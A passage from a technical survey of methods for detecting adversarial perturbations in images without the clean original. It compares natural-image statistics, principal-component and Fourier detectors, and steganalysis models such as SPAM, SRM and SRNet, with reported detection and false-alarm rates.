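The MSCN formula is nearly the same as the one for adversarial magnification, but its local mean includes pixels from both sides of an edge, which leaves faint outlines of objects in the result.

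The two methods differ more in the divisor, to which magnification adds a share of the whole image's deviation, typically several grey levels, while BRISQUE adds only 1. In the earlier example, a perturbation made a magnified patch of sky look three times as busy. With the MSCN formula and C = 1, the deviation of the same sky rises from about 0.43 to 0.73, less than double, and that of the gravel stays at 0.96. The normalisation cancels part of the increase that a viewer would notice, so the detector depends more on the shape of the histogram and the neighbour products.

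The 18 numbers vary among clean photographs, so a perturbation has to change them by more than this natural variation to be detected. The threshold therefore has to come from other images, and it suits a new image only if those images resemble it.

The histograms also discard location, so the detector mixes a perturbation confined to a small patch of sky with the rest of the image. A person looking at a magnified picture could spot the perturbation. The detector's advantages are that it gives the same answer every time and that researchers have measured its error rates.

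### Clean images that break the premise

Mittal and colleagues define a natural image as one captured by an optical camera and not artificially processed on a computer. Drawings, screenshots and generated images fall outside that definition. They show one artificial image whose coefficients do not follow a bell curve, and when they tested BRISQUE on a collection of 25 images, they excluded the only artificial one.

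An image can depart far from natural-image statistics without having been attacked. For example, a screenshot of text has a flat background, so most of its coefficients are exactly 0. Suppose nine tenths are 0 and the rest, around the letters, are +1 or −1. The average magnitude and the average square are then both 0.1, so the ratio used to find k is 0.1² / 0.1 = 0.1. That gives a k of about 0.25, compared with 2 for a typical photograph.

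A detector trained only on lightly compressed photographs could also mistake heavy compression in a genuine photograph for an attack. BRISQUE's numbers are designed to change with JPEG compression, and the classifier that identified distortions recognised it 88.9% of the time. The effect of generated images is harder to predict, because a generator that imitates photographs may reproduce some of their statistics and miss others. Kherchouche and his co-authors tested neither heavily compressed photographs nor generated images.

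Their results on handwritten digits show that the clean images don't have to be natural. In practice, the baseline is whatever clean images the detector trained on. After training on 1,000 clean digits, the detector wrongly flagged only 1.9% of clean digits, even though they have flat black backgrounds.

Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the detector's false-positive rate of about 22% on Tiny-ImageNet to noise in clean images. They suggest adding noisy images to the training set and labelling them as clean. This should reduce false alarms, but may also make the detector miss weak perturbations that resemble noise.

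An image unlike anything in the training set creates a further difficulty. The support vector machine must call it either clean or perturbed, and the answer may mean little. A related quality measure, NIQE, avoids the forced choice by learning from clean photographs alone. As *VCR* (2026), a paper on brightening dark photographs, describes it, NIQE calculates a distance:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

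Here f is the list of measurements from the image, μ is their average over clean photographs, and Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together, so a measurement that differs widely between clean photographs counts for less. A detector built this way would need no examples of attacks, but it would give a clean drawing a high score, as it would a perturbed photograph, because both are far from the photographs it learned from.

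## Looking for excess fine detail: principal components and Fourier spectra

Most of the contrast in a photograph comes from coarse structure, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and much less comes from differences between neighboring pixels. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that CIFAR-10 images have, on average, most of their strength at low frequencies, in patterns that change slowly across the picture. Random noise is equally strong at every frequency, so adding it to a photograph hardly affects the coarse structure but can noticeably increase the fine detail. If adversarial perturbations do the same, a detector can look for them by checking whether an image contains too much fine detail.

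### Principal components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector of this kind from principal components, which are patterns calculated from a set of training images. The first component is the pattern along which those images differ most, and each later one accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are 3,072 components, and the right mixture of them reproduces any image exactly. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) shows that the first few components account for most of the variance in this dataset. In photographs, these tend to be broad areas of light and dark, while the low-ranked components are fine ripples.

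A component's coefficient is the amount of that component in an image. The detector divides each coefficient by its standard deviation across the training images. This step, called whitening, gives more weight to changes in components where clean images vary less.

Suppose images had only two neighbouring pixels. Neighbours usually resemble each other, so in the first component both pixels brighten together, and in the second component one pixel brightens as the other darkens. Let the two coefficients have standard deviations of 60 and 3 grey levels. Raising both pixels by 3 changes the first coefficient by √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, or 0.07 standard deviations. Raising one pixel by 3 and lowering the other by 3 changes the second coefficient by the same amount, which is 1.4 standard deviations. After whitening, the second perturbation is therefore 20 times as large as the first, although they are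 the same size in the image.

The detector's score is the variance of the lowest-ranked whitened coefficients, which for CIFAR-10 are those from the 2,500th onwards. For FGSM with a step of 10 grey levels, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUC of 1.0 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For an attack that took repeated steps of about one grey level, the AUC was 1.0 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet. When they searched for adversarial images with a normal variance, they found none on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried, so evading the detector looked difficult.

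Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined the detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They reproduced the effect on MNIST but traced it to the blank borders around the digits. Border pixels are almost always exactly 0 in clean digits, so the last components have practically no variance, and whitening greatly magnifies any change to the border. This explains why every FGSM digit in the original paper lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. They also found that an adaptive attacker could evade the detector.

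The two papers' CIFAR-10 results probably disagree because their perturbations differed in size. Hendrycks and Gimpel used large FGSM steps and kept an adversarial image only if the network gave the attacker's chosen label a probability above 50%. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that would work. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, their mean L2 distortion was about 0.17, or roughly 0.8 grey levels per value.

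Principal components are also awkward to calculate for large images. The calculation starts from a table of how every pair of pixel values varies together, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels that table has about 23 billion entries. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) avoids this by working with the rows of a single image. The Fourier transform doesn't have this problem because its patterns are fixed in advance.

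### The Fourier transform of a row of pixels

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. For a row of N pixels x₀, x₁, and so on, the coefficient at frequency k is:

F(k) = Σ xₙ × e^(−2πikn/N)

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine that complete k cycles across the row. The sum is large if the row contains a wave of that frequency. Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its phase gives the wave's position. An image has two dimensions, so its waves can also run vertically or diagonally.

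The table gives the magnitudes for four rows of eight pixels:

| Row | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: every pixel is 100 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat row plus a checkerboard: 102, 98, 102, 98, … | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Gentle shading: one wave that rises and falls by 20 | 800 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same shading plus a slow perturbation of up to 2 | 800 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

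The checkerboard changes each pixel by only 2 grey levels, but the whole change falls on a single frequency, whose magnitude rises from 0 to 16 (102 − 98 + 102 − 98 + … = 16). The slow perturbation also changes no pixel by more than 2, but it raises a magnitude from 80 to 88. Shading varies much more than that between photographs, so the change is not suspicious.

The table omits frequencies 5, 6 and 7 because their magnitudes repeat those of 3, 2 and 1. The highest frequency is therefore k = 4, in the middle of the full list.

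### Detectors that read the spectrum

*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) presents two detectors based on Fourier coefficients. The first uses only the image. It calculates the coefficients' magnitudes for the red, green and blue channels of a 32 by 32 pixel picture and passes them to logistic regression, a simple method that learns a weight for each number. The second applies the Fourier transform to the activations inside the network under attack. It is a useful comparison, although it doesn't rely on the image alone.

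They attacked a network called VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. FGSM and PGD could change each value by up to about 8 grey levels. The researchers kept only successful attacks, paired each adversarial image with its clean original, and set aside a fifth of the roughly 7,000 to 8,000 pairs for testing. The table gives the AUC, using the phase-based version of the activation detector:

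| Attack | Image only, CIFAR-10 | Image only, CIFAR-100 | Activations, CIFAR-10 | Activations, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.951 | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| DeepFool | 0.609 | 0.622 | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.933 | 0.840 |

The image detector works very well against FGSM and PGD but is almost useless against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which minimise the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 51% of the Carlini-Wagner images, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 42% of the clean ones. Harder and her co-authors also made the task easier by training a separate detector for each attack. A detector trained on FGSM did nearly as well on PGD, and vice versa, but training on DeepFool did not help with Carlini-Wagner. Detectors that used the phases of the image's Fourier coefficients were barely better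 than chance against every attack, with AUCs between 0.505 and 0.528.

Harder and colleagues then gave the image detector only some of the frequencies. Against an attack that repeats small FGSM steps, the AUC was 0.54 with frequencies numbered 0 to 8, about 0.98 with either 8 to 16 or 16 to 24, and 0.59 with 24 to 32. They concluded that attacks mainly affect the middle frequencies. But if the numbering follows the formula in their paper, the highest frequency of a 32-pixel row is number 16, and the numbers above 16 mirror those below. In that case, the two useful bands contained the finest detail in the picture, which supports the original premise better than their interpretation does.

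### Detection rates fall with the size of the perturbation

Some of the same researchers tested both kinds of detector on AutoAttack in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021). The abstract reports that the image detector had an accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels, but these figures are true-positive rates, which don't count false alarms.

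The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of perturbed images that the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If the test sets contained equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, the F1 scores imply these false-positive rates for the image detector:

| Limit in grey levels | CIFAR-10, perturbed images flagged | CIFAR-10, clean images flagged | ImageNet, perturbed images flagged | ImageNet, clean images flagged |
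|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 4% | 99% | 29% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 13% | 91% | 45% |
| 2 | 95% | 28% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 77% | 41% | 56% | 55% |

At a limit of 1 grey level on ImageNet, the detector does no better than guessing, although the attack still fools the classifier on 99.9% of images. The activation detector does better, catching 83% of the perturbed images at 2 grey levels on ImageNet, with a false-positive rate of about 19%, calculated in the same way.

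The headline results are weak evidence of how well the detector handles some of AutoAttack's four attacks. In standard mode, each attack receives only the images on which the previous ones failed, so most of the perturbations probably come from the first, a version of PGD. When Lorenz and colleagues ran the four separately on CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels, the image detector had an F1 score of 94 out of 100 for that version of PGD but only 60 for FAB, which looks for a minimal perturbation. A detector that flagged every image in a balanced test would score 67.

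### Are perturbations really high-frequency?

Early measurements on CIFAR-10 mostly supported the premise. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) compared 200 images with their adversarial versions and found that every attack tested changed mainly the middle and high frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. A detector can still use the high-frequency part, because natural images have so little strength there. But against a network hardened by adversarial training, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and resembled natural images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, likewise found that PGD perturbations against a hardened CIFAR-10 network emphasised high frequencies less.

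In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argued that the high-frequency account came largely from experiments on CIFAR-10. They measured how strongly a network's output responded to each frequency of a PGD perturbation. The response was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, and other network designs gave similar results. This may partly explain why the image detector did worse on ImageNet in the AutoAttack study. Image size does not fully explain the difference between datasets, because in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the high-frequency part of a perturbation did more damage than the low-frequency part on CIFAR-10 but less on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size.

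The frequencies at which adversarial images cause errors also depend on the type of network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed the fine detail from adversarial images and gradually restored it. They compared convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of an image, with vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate all the patches to one another. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40% as detail returned, then fell to zero once the middle and high frequencies were restored. Transformers began to fail earlier, at low and middle frequencies. The pattern held for four attacks and three datasets.

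In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations against convolutional networks trained on ImageNet had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. The result was much the same for PGD and FGSM and for limits of 3 to 5 grey levels. This later result seems to contradict Maiya and colleagues, but it comes from adding up the power of all waves at each frequency, whatever their direction. A two-dimensional image has more distinct waves at higher frequencies, so even noise with equal power in every wave would produce a rising curve.

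Shao and colleagues also measured the strength of the perturbation itself, whereas Maiya and colleagues measured the network's sensitivity to it. The two can differ because FGSM and the usual form of PGD keep only the sign of the gradient. This turns a smooth gradient into abrupt steps up and down and, as Maiya and colleagues note, moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. An attack can therefore leave fine detail even if the network responds mostly to coarser patterns. This may be another reason why SpectralDefense caught FGSM and PGD much more often than DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which don't reduce the perturbation to signs.

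### Low-frequency perturbations and noisy photographs

An attacker can also restrict a perturbation to low frequencies, though it sometimes has to be larger and more visible as a result. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Low-frequency perturbations needed a limit of about 16 grey levels to do as much damage as high-frequency ones did with a limit of 2, and they left conspicuous wavy marks. A person might notice these marks even if a spectral detector missed the perturbation.

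Other results suggest that avoiding high frequencies is not always such a disadvantage for the attacker. Maiya and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations were imperceptible on the larger image collections. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks on vision-language models had high success rates at 8 grey levels whether they used low frequencies, high frequencies or all of them. The perturbations in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which come from an image generator's decoder, are concentrated near zero frequency even though the attack does not explicitly limit their frequencies.

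Neither SpectralDefense nor the AutoAttack study tested its detectors on perturbations like these. The image detectors would probably miss many of them because normal differences in shading hide the change (see the last row of the Fourier table). The smooth adversarial examples that magnification does not reveal would be similarly hard to detect in flat areas. A detector trained on low-frequency attacks might do somewhat better, but it would have to find a small change at the frequencies where clean photographs vary most. Yin and colleagues argue more broadly that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the attacker makes them, and they attribute many false claims about detection to this.

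Grainy photographs could also cause false alarms here. Yin and colleagues found that ordinary additive noise, like PGD perturbations, was strong at high frequencies relative to natural images. Both detector studies took their clean test images from the same standard collections as their training images.

The distribution of fine detail might separate perturbed images from clean ones better than its total amount. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, added measurements of this kind to detectors of AI-generated images, including kurtosis, which is high if a few values are far larger than the rest. Together with other changes, these measurements raised the best existing detector's accuracy under attack from 81.9% to 97.15%. This evidence is indirect because the attackers in those tests altered the image generator rather than perturbing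 a finished image.

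## Treating the perturbation as a hidden message

Least-significant-bit matching, a simple form of steganography, hides a message in a photograph by randomly raising or lowering pixel values by one grey level so that their last binary digits encode the message. The changes are invisible to the eye but can leave statistical traces, which steganalysis tries to detect. The analyst normally has only the suspect image, as does a defender looking for an adversarial perturbation.

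Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010), in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, explain why hiding a message leaves traces. A camera's sensor adds noise to each pixel more or less independently, but the camera then interpolates colours, reduces noise and filters the picture, which mixes information from neighbouring pixels. The noise in a finished photograph therefore follows patterns from one pixel to the next. Changes that encode a message do not follow these patterns. Most adversarial perturbations don't either, because the attacker chooses each change for its effect on the model.

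### Hidden messages and adversarial images

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, were apparently the first to test a method from steganalysis on adversarial images. Their detector predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

prediction = (sum of the four side neighbours) / 2 − (sum of the four diagonal neighbours) / 4

Where brightness changes steadily, the prediction of a pixel from its neighbours is exact. If a perturbation there raises a pixel and its diagonal neighbours by 2 grey levels and lowers the side neighbours by 2, the prediction falls by 6 while the pixel rises by 2, which leaves a residual of 8. The detector averages the residuals over the image, giving less weight to busy areas, and flags the image if the average is above a threshold.

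Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean handwritten digits, and the detector never flagged a clean digit in their tests. It missed every PGD image with perturbations limited to about 13 grey levels. It caught 53% at about 26 grey levels, 98% at 38 and all from 51 upwards. These perturbations are large, and the black background of the digits makes them easier to find because almost any change there makes the prediction wrong.

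Perturbations against a network hardened by adversarial training were much harder to detect because they changed neighbouring pixels more uniformly, so the neighbours still predicted each pixel well. The detector caught 5% of them at 77 grey levels and 85% at 102. But the hardened network still correctly classified most images with the smaller perturbations. When it classified only the images that the detector let through, the combined accuracy never fell below 96%.

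The comparison with hidden messages has a limit, which Schöttle and colleagues also point out. Messages are hidden using a scheme that somebody designed, so an analyst can look for ways in which the scheme's output differs from ordinary images. An attacker wants to move an image from one class to another, such as from cats to dogs, and both classes consist of natural images. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) note in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* that perfect adversarial images would have the same distribution as natural ones, which would leave steganalysis with nothing to find. Existing attacks leave traces because they push an image across the model's boundary between classes without making it look like a natural member of the new class.

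The attacker also has no message to preserve. In *Stego Battlefield*, a 2026 comparison of hiding and detection methods, one requirement for hiding a payload is that the recipient can reliably recover it. An adversarial perturbation only has to change the model's output.

### SPAM: differences between neighbours

An 8-bit greyscale image allows 65,536 pairs of neighbouring pixel values, and many are too rare to estimate their frequency reliably from one image. Pevný and colleagues found that, in about 10,700 photographs, the difference between neighbouring pixels had nearly the same distribution whether the pixels were dark or fairly bright. An analyst can therefore ignore the brightness and study the differences, which have only 511 possible values.

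Their subtractive pixel adjacency model (SPAM) works in three steps:

1. It subtracts from each pixel the next pixel in the same direction.
2. It looks at each pair of successive differences and calculates how often each possible value comes next. These shares are transition probabilities. SPAM uses only differences from −3 to 3, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 of them.
3. It repeats this in eight directions. It averages the results for the four horizontal and vertical directions into one set of 343 probabilities and those for the four diagonal directions into another, which makes 686 numbers in total.

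The table shows a simplified version for a row of nine pixels, in which each difference depends only on the one before it. The perturbation raises or lowers every pixel by one grey level in an irregular pattern.

| | Clean original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100, 101, 102, 103, 103, 103, 102, 101, 100 | 101, 102, 101, 104, 102, 102, 103, 100, 101 |
| Differences | −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, −3, 2, 0, −1, 3, −1 |
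| Values that follow −1 | −1, −1, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Values that follow 0 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| Values that follow 1 | 1, 1 | −3 |

In the clean row, another −1 follows a −1 two times out of three, and another 1 always follows a 1. Both probabilities fall to zero in the perturbed row. They fall because successive differences share a pixel. If that pixel rises by 1, the difference before it falls by 1 and the difference after it rises by 1. Successive differences are usually alike in a smoothly shaded area, but independent changes to the pixels tend to push them in opposite directions.

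If an attack shifts two neighbouring pixels by the same amount, their difference does not change. The smooth adversarial examples that escape magnification would therefore be hard for SPAM to detect in flat areas.

A classifier then learns from examples which combinations of the 686 numbers indicate tampering.

### SRM: many predictions instead of one

SPAM relies on one crude prediction, that a pixel equals its neighbour. The Spatial Rich Model (SRM) uses 45 predictors, each of which removes a different kind of image content. For example, the middle pixel of the row 118, 120, 122 differs from either neighbour by 2 because the area is shaded. Predicting it from the average of both neighbours gives 120, so the residual is 0 and any change to the pixel would stand out.

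Some predictors combine several residuals by taking their minimum or maximum. Beside a vertical edge, the difference from the horizontal neighbour might be 60 and the difference from the vertical neighbour only 1. The minimum keeps the 1, so the edge doesn't hide a small change there. If the large difference were −60, the maximum would keep the 1.

SRM next divides the residuals by a fixed step, rounds them and caps extreme values. It then counts how often each run of four neighbouring residuals occurs. If each residual can take five values, from −2 to 2, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible runs. In an unperturbed patch of sky, most runs might be 0, 0, 0, 0. A perturbation would change some of them to runs such as 1, −1, 0, 1.

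The different predictors and rounding steps produce many such tables of counts. The full model has 106 parts and yields 34,671 numbers per image, according to *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a software collection from DDE Lab, the Binghamton University research group where Fridrich works.

### Results on large photographs

In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018), Liu, Zhang and colleagues applied both models to 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. They made an adversarial version of each photograph, with VGG-16 as the target network, and set aside 10,000 photographs for testing. Their classifier combined many simple linear classifiers, each of which used a random selection of the SPAM or SRM numbers.

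The researchers also tested enhanced versions of SPAM and SRM, which give more weight to the pixels that an attack is likely to change. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the true-positive rate and the second is the false-positive rate:

| Attack | SPAM | Enhanced SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit of 2 grey levels | 94% / 5% | 97% / 3% | 98% / 2% | 98% / 2% |
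| FGSM, limit of 8 grey levels | 97% / 3% | 98% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% |
| Repeated FGSM, limit of 2 grey levels | 94% / 6% | 96% / 3% | 97% / 3% | 97% / 3% |
| DeepFool | 85% / 14% | 86% / 11% | 95% / 6% | 95% / 5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 68% / 30% | 83% / 20% | 91% / 12% | 93% / 8% |

SPAM works well against FGSM but poorly against Carlini-Wagner, where it wrongly flags almost a third of clean photographs. SRM does much better against Carlini-Wagner. Liu and colleagues also used the same images to test a detector that uses network activations, and it caught only 52% of the Carlini-Wagner images and wrongly flagged 47% of the clean ones.

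Rates will probably be lower in practice, because Liu and colleagues tested each detector on the same attack it was trained on. They acknowledge that a defender would not know the attack, and suggest running a series of detectors trained on different attacks, although the detectors' false alarms would add up.

The choice of photographs probably helped as well. Pevný and colleagues warn that steganalysis accuracy varies greatly between image collections. Hidden messages are much harder to detect in scanned photographs, which are noisy, than in photographs that JPEG compression has smoothed. ImageNet consists mostly of JPEG files from the web, so it is probably one of the easier collections.

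### Weighting the pixels an attack would change

The enhancement comes from steganalysis, where an analyst can often guess which parts of an image someone would use to hide a message. DDE Lab's collection includes maxSRM, a version of SRM that uses such guesses. Ordinary SRM adds 1 to the count for each run of four residuals. The enhanced version adds the largest of the four pixels' weights, so a run with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 adds 0.7. Enhanced SPAM similarly multiplies its transition probabilities by the weights of the pixels involved.

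To obtain the weights for FGSM, Liu and colleagues calculated how sensitive the network's error was to each pixel for 100 randomly chosen target classes, then averaged the results. For Carlini-Wagner, they ran the attack towards 100 classes and recorded how much each pixel changed. They report that a clean original and its adversarial image give quite similar weights. Reference-free detection depends on this similarity, because a defender can calculate the weights only from the suspect image.

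The weights help SPAM most. Against Carlini-Wagner, they raised its true-positive rate by 15 percentage points and lowered its false-positive rate by about 11. The corresponding improvements for SRM were about 2.5 and 4 points.

The weights are harder to justify for FGSM, because that attack changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. A large gradient therefore doesn't make a pixel more likely to change. The weights still improved SPAM's results, perhaps because they contain information about how the network responds to the image.

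The enhanced detectors also need access to the model under attack, and they can be slow. Running the Carlini-Wagner attack 100 times in sequence would take well over an hour per suspect image at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured on a different network. Ordinary SPAM and SRM avoid both problems.

### Why small images defeat the method

Liu and colleagues say that their method does not perform very well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. A 32 by 32 pixel image has only 928 horizontal runs of three differences for estimating 343 transition probabilities, or fewer than three runs per probability. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49,504 runs, or about 144 per probability. Estimates from a small image therefore vary so much by chance that a perturbation's effect is hard to distinguish.

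The problem is worse for SRM, which extracts 34,671 numbers from an image that may have only 1,024 pixels per colour. A detector that uses 18 numbers has much less to estimate, which may be why natural-image statistics gave useful results on CIFAR-10. Shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels probably also weakens the relations between pixels that steganalysis relies on, because neighbouring pixels then show parts of the scene that were far apart in the original.

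Schöttle and colleagues' success with handwritten digits doesn't contradict this. Their detector calculates one number per image, and the digits have flat backgrounds and carried large perturbations.

### Why whole pixel values matter

Image files normally store grey levels as whole numbers, but many attacks produce fractions. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (2020), Bonnet, Furon and Bas looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two major conferences in 2019. In 88% of them, the attacks produced fractional values that no ordinary image file could store.

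Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels can destroy a perturbation. If FGSM adds or subtracts 0.4 grey levels, every pixel rounds back to its original value. A step of 0.6 rounds to 1, which makes the perturbation larger. For less regular perturbations, Bonnet and colleagues calculated that rounding reduces the L2 distortion if the typical change is below about 0.28 grey levels. In their experience, rounding almost always stopped an adversarial image from fooling the network.

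Bonnet and colleagues argue that even an attacker who has a copy of the model, and can feed fractional values directly into it, must eventually submit a readable file to somebody else's system. They add that checking for fractional values would be the simplest defence and would block most published attacks.

Fractional pixel values can also make a detector look better than it is. If the clean images in an experiment contain whole numbers and the adversarial ones don't, a detector may learn to recognise the fractions, and its high score would be poor evidence of how well it works on real files. DDE Lab warns of a similar problem with its own software, where two versions of one program use different JPEG routines. If a researcher processed clean images with one version and message-carrying images with the other, the detector would partly be recognising the software, and its error rates would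 be artificially low.

### SRNet and perturbations of less than one grey level

In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet and colleagues tested detectors on adversarial images with whole-number pixel values. They rounded the output of three attacks in a way that kept the images adversarial where possible. The fourth attack, DDN (decoupling direction and norm), already produces whole numbers. The target was EfficientNet-b0, a more recent classifier than VGG-16, and the photographs again came from ImageNet.

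The researchers compared SRM with a version that also uses colour and with SRNet, a neural network for steganalysis. Ordinary image classifiers repeatedly merge neighbouring values, a step called pooling, which helps them recognise objects but can average out faint changes. For example, changes of +1, −1, +1 and −1 average to zero. According to *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), SRNet's early layers calculate residuals and omit pooling to preserve the weak signal. SRNet therefore learns its own predictors instead of using a fixed list.

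Bonnet and colleagues trained all three detectors on 15,651 pairs of clean and FGSM images, without showing them any other attack. They set each threshold to give a false-positive rate of 5%. The table gives the true-positive rates and the mean L2 distortion in grey levels:

| Attack | L2 distortion | SRM | Colour version of SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 72% | 83% | 94% |
| PGD with an L2 limit | 84 | 65% | 81% | 93% |
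| Carlini-Wagner | 97 | 69% | 84% | 95% |
| DDN | 186 | 80% | 92% | 95% |

These perturbations are much smaller than they may seem from the L2 figures, because each photograph has 150,528 values. In an image with an L2 distortion of 84, the squares of the changes add up to 7,056. Any value that changes must change by at least one grey level, so at most 7,056 values, just under 5%, can differ from the original. SRNet detected 93% of such images. By contrast, the Fourier detector did no better than guessing on ImageNet when changes were limited to one grey level.

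SRNet also detected three attacks it was not trained on as well as it detected FGSM. This may be because whole-number pixel values make the attacks more alike, since the smallest change any of them can make to a pixel is one grey level. Only 5.9% of the PGD attempts fooled both the classifier and SRNet.

Bonnet and colleagues got much worse results with SRM than Liu and colleagues did, and they suggest that finer attacks or rounding may explain the difference. The size of the perturbations supports the first explanation. Liu and colleagues' weakest version of FGSM allowed changes of up to 2 grey levels, whereas Bonnet and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that worked on each image, and the typical change was about 0.7 grey levels. But SRM caught only 72% of the FGSM images even after being trained on FGSM.

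The experiments differed in other ways too. Bonnet and colleagues calculated SRM from brightness alone, and the colour version caught 11 to 16 percentage points more of the images. They also used a different classifier on the SRM values.

SRM is still effective at detecting some hidden messages. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026), a support vector machine using SRM was more than 99% accurate on all but one of the methods tested for hiding a whole picture inside another, and 80% accurate on the remaining one. But a hidden picture is a large payload, so this result doesn't mean SRM would find a faint adversarial perturbation.

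Detectors that learn the relevant traces from examples do not need a network designed for steganalysis. *ForensicsSAM* (2025), a system for finding forged areas in photographs, includes a detector built on ResNet-18, a general-purpose image network. Training groups clean images together in the network's internal representation and pushes adversarial images away from them. The paper argues that adversarial noise, unlike random noise, has a structure that differs from natural-image statistics.

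### Perturbations that follow the rules of steganography

Steganography has developed alongside steganalysis, and attackers can borrow its methods for choosing changes that are hard to detect. Bonnet and colleagues used such methods to place PGD perturbations and tested them on the same detectors. SRNet's true-positive rate fell from 93% to 44%, and to 21% in another setting. The colour version of SRM caught 5% and 4%, which is no better than chance at a false-positive rate of 5%.

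The less detectable perturbations were larger, with a mean L2 distortion of 168 in the first setting and 232 in the second, compared with 84 for the ordinary version. Bonnet and colleagues report that even the most distorted examples looked unchanged to the eye. In the second setting, about 70% of attempts fooled both the classifier and SRNet. A detector that catches small perturbations may therefore miss larger ones, even when both come from the same basic attack.

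Not every steganographic method worked so well for the attacker. With two others, SRNet still caught between 83% and 86% of the images.

Bonnet and colleagues concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender, and their abstract describes the resulting perturbations as "statistically undetectable". This overstates the result, since SRNet's 21% detection rate is still about four times its false-positive rate. The abstract of a follow-up, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, uses the more cautious phrase "less statistically detectable". The detectors had also been trained only on ordinary FGSM images. Retraining them on the new perturbations, which Bonnet and colleagues left to future work, might recover some of the lost accuracy.

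Liu and colleagues hoped their detectors would be harder to evade because attackers could not directly apply the usual gradient methods to detectors that were not neural networks. But in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) reduced the AUC of a SPAM-based detector to about 0.5, although they had rebuilt the detector with a small neural network and did not test SRM.

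## Making a stand-in for the original from the image itself

A defender who doesn't have the clean original can make a stand-in for it by blurring, compressing or reconstructing the suspect image. Ideally, this weakens any perturbation but preserves the main content of the picture, so that comparing the stand-in with the suspect image reveals an attack.

The defender can compare the image with its filtered copy pixel by pixel. Subtracting the copy leaves a residual, so this is close to what magnification and steganalysis do. The defender can instead give both versions to the model and compare its outputs. A slightly blurred panda is still easy to recognise, so blurring a clean photograph should hardly change the output. If a perturbation has changed the output from "panda" to "dog", a little blurring may be enough to restore "panda". This second method needs the model's outputs but usually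 not its inner layers.

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, found that averaging each pixel with its close neighbours restored the correct answer for many adversarial images. This early result suggested that a stand-in made from the image itself could work.

### Checking whether the label changes

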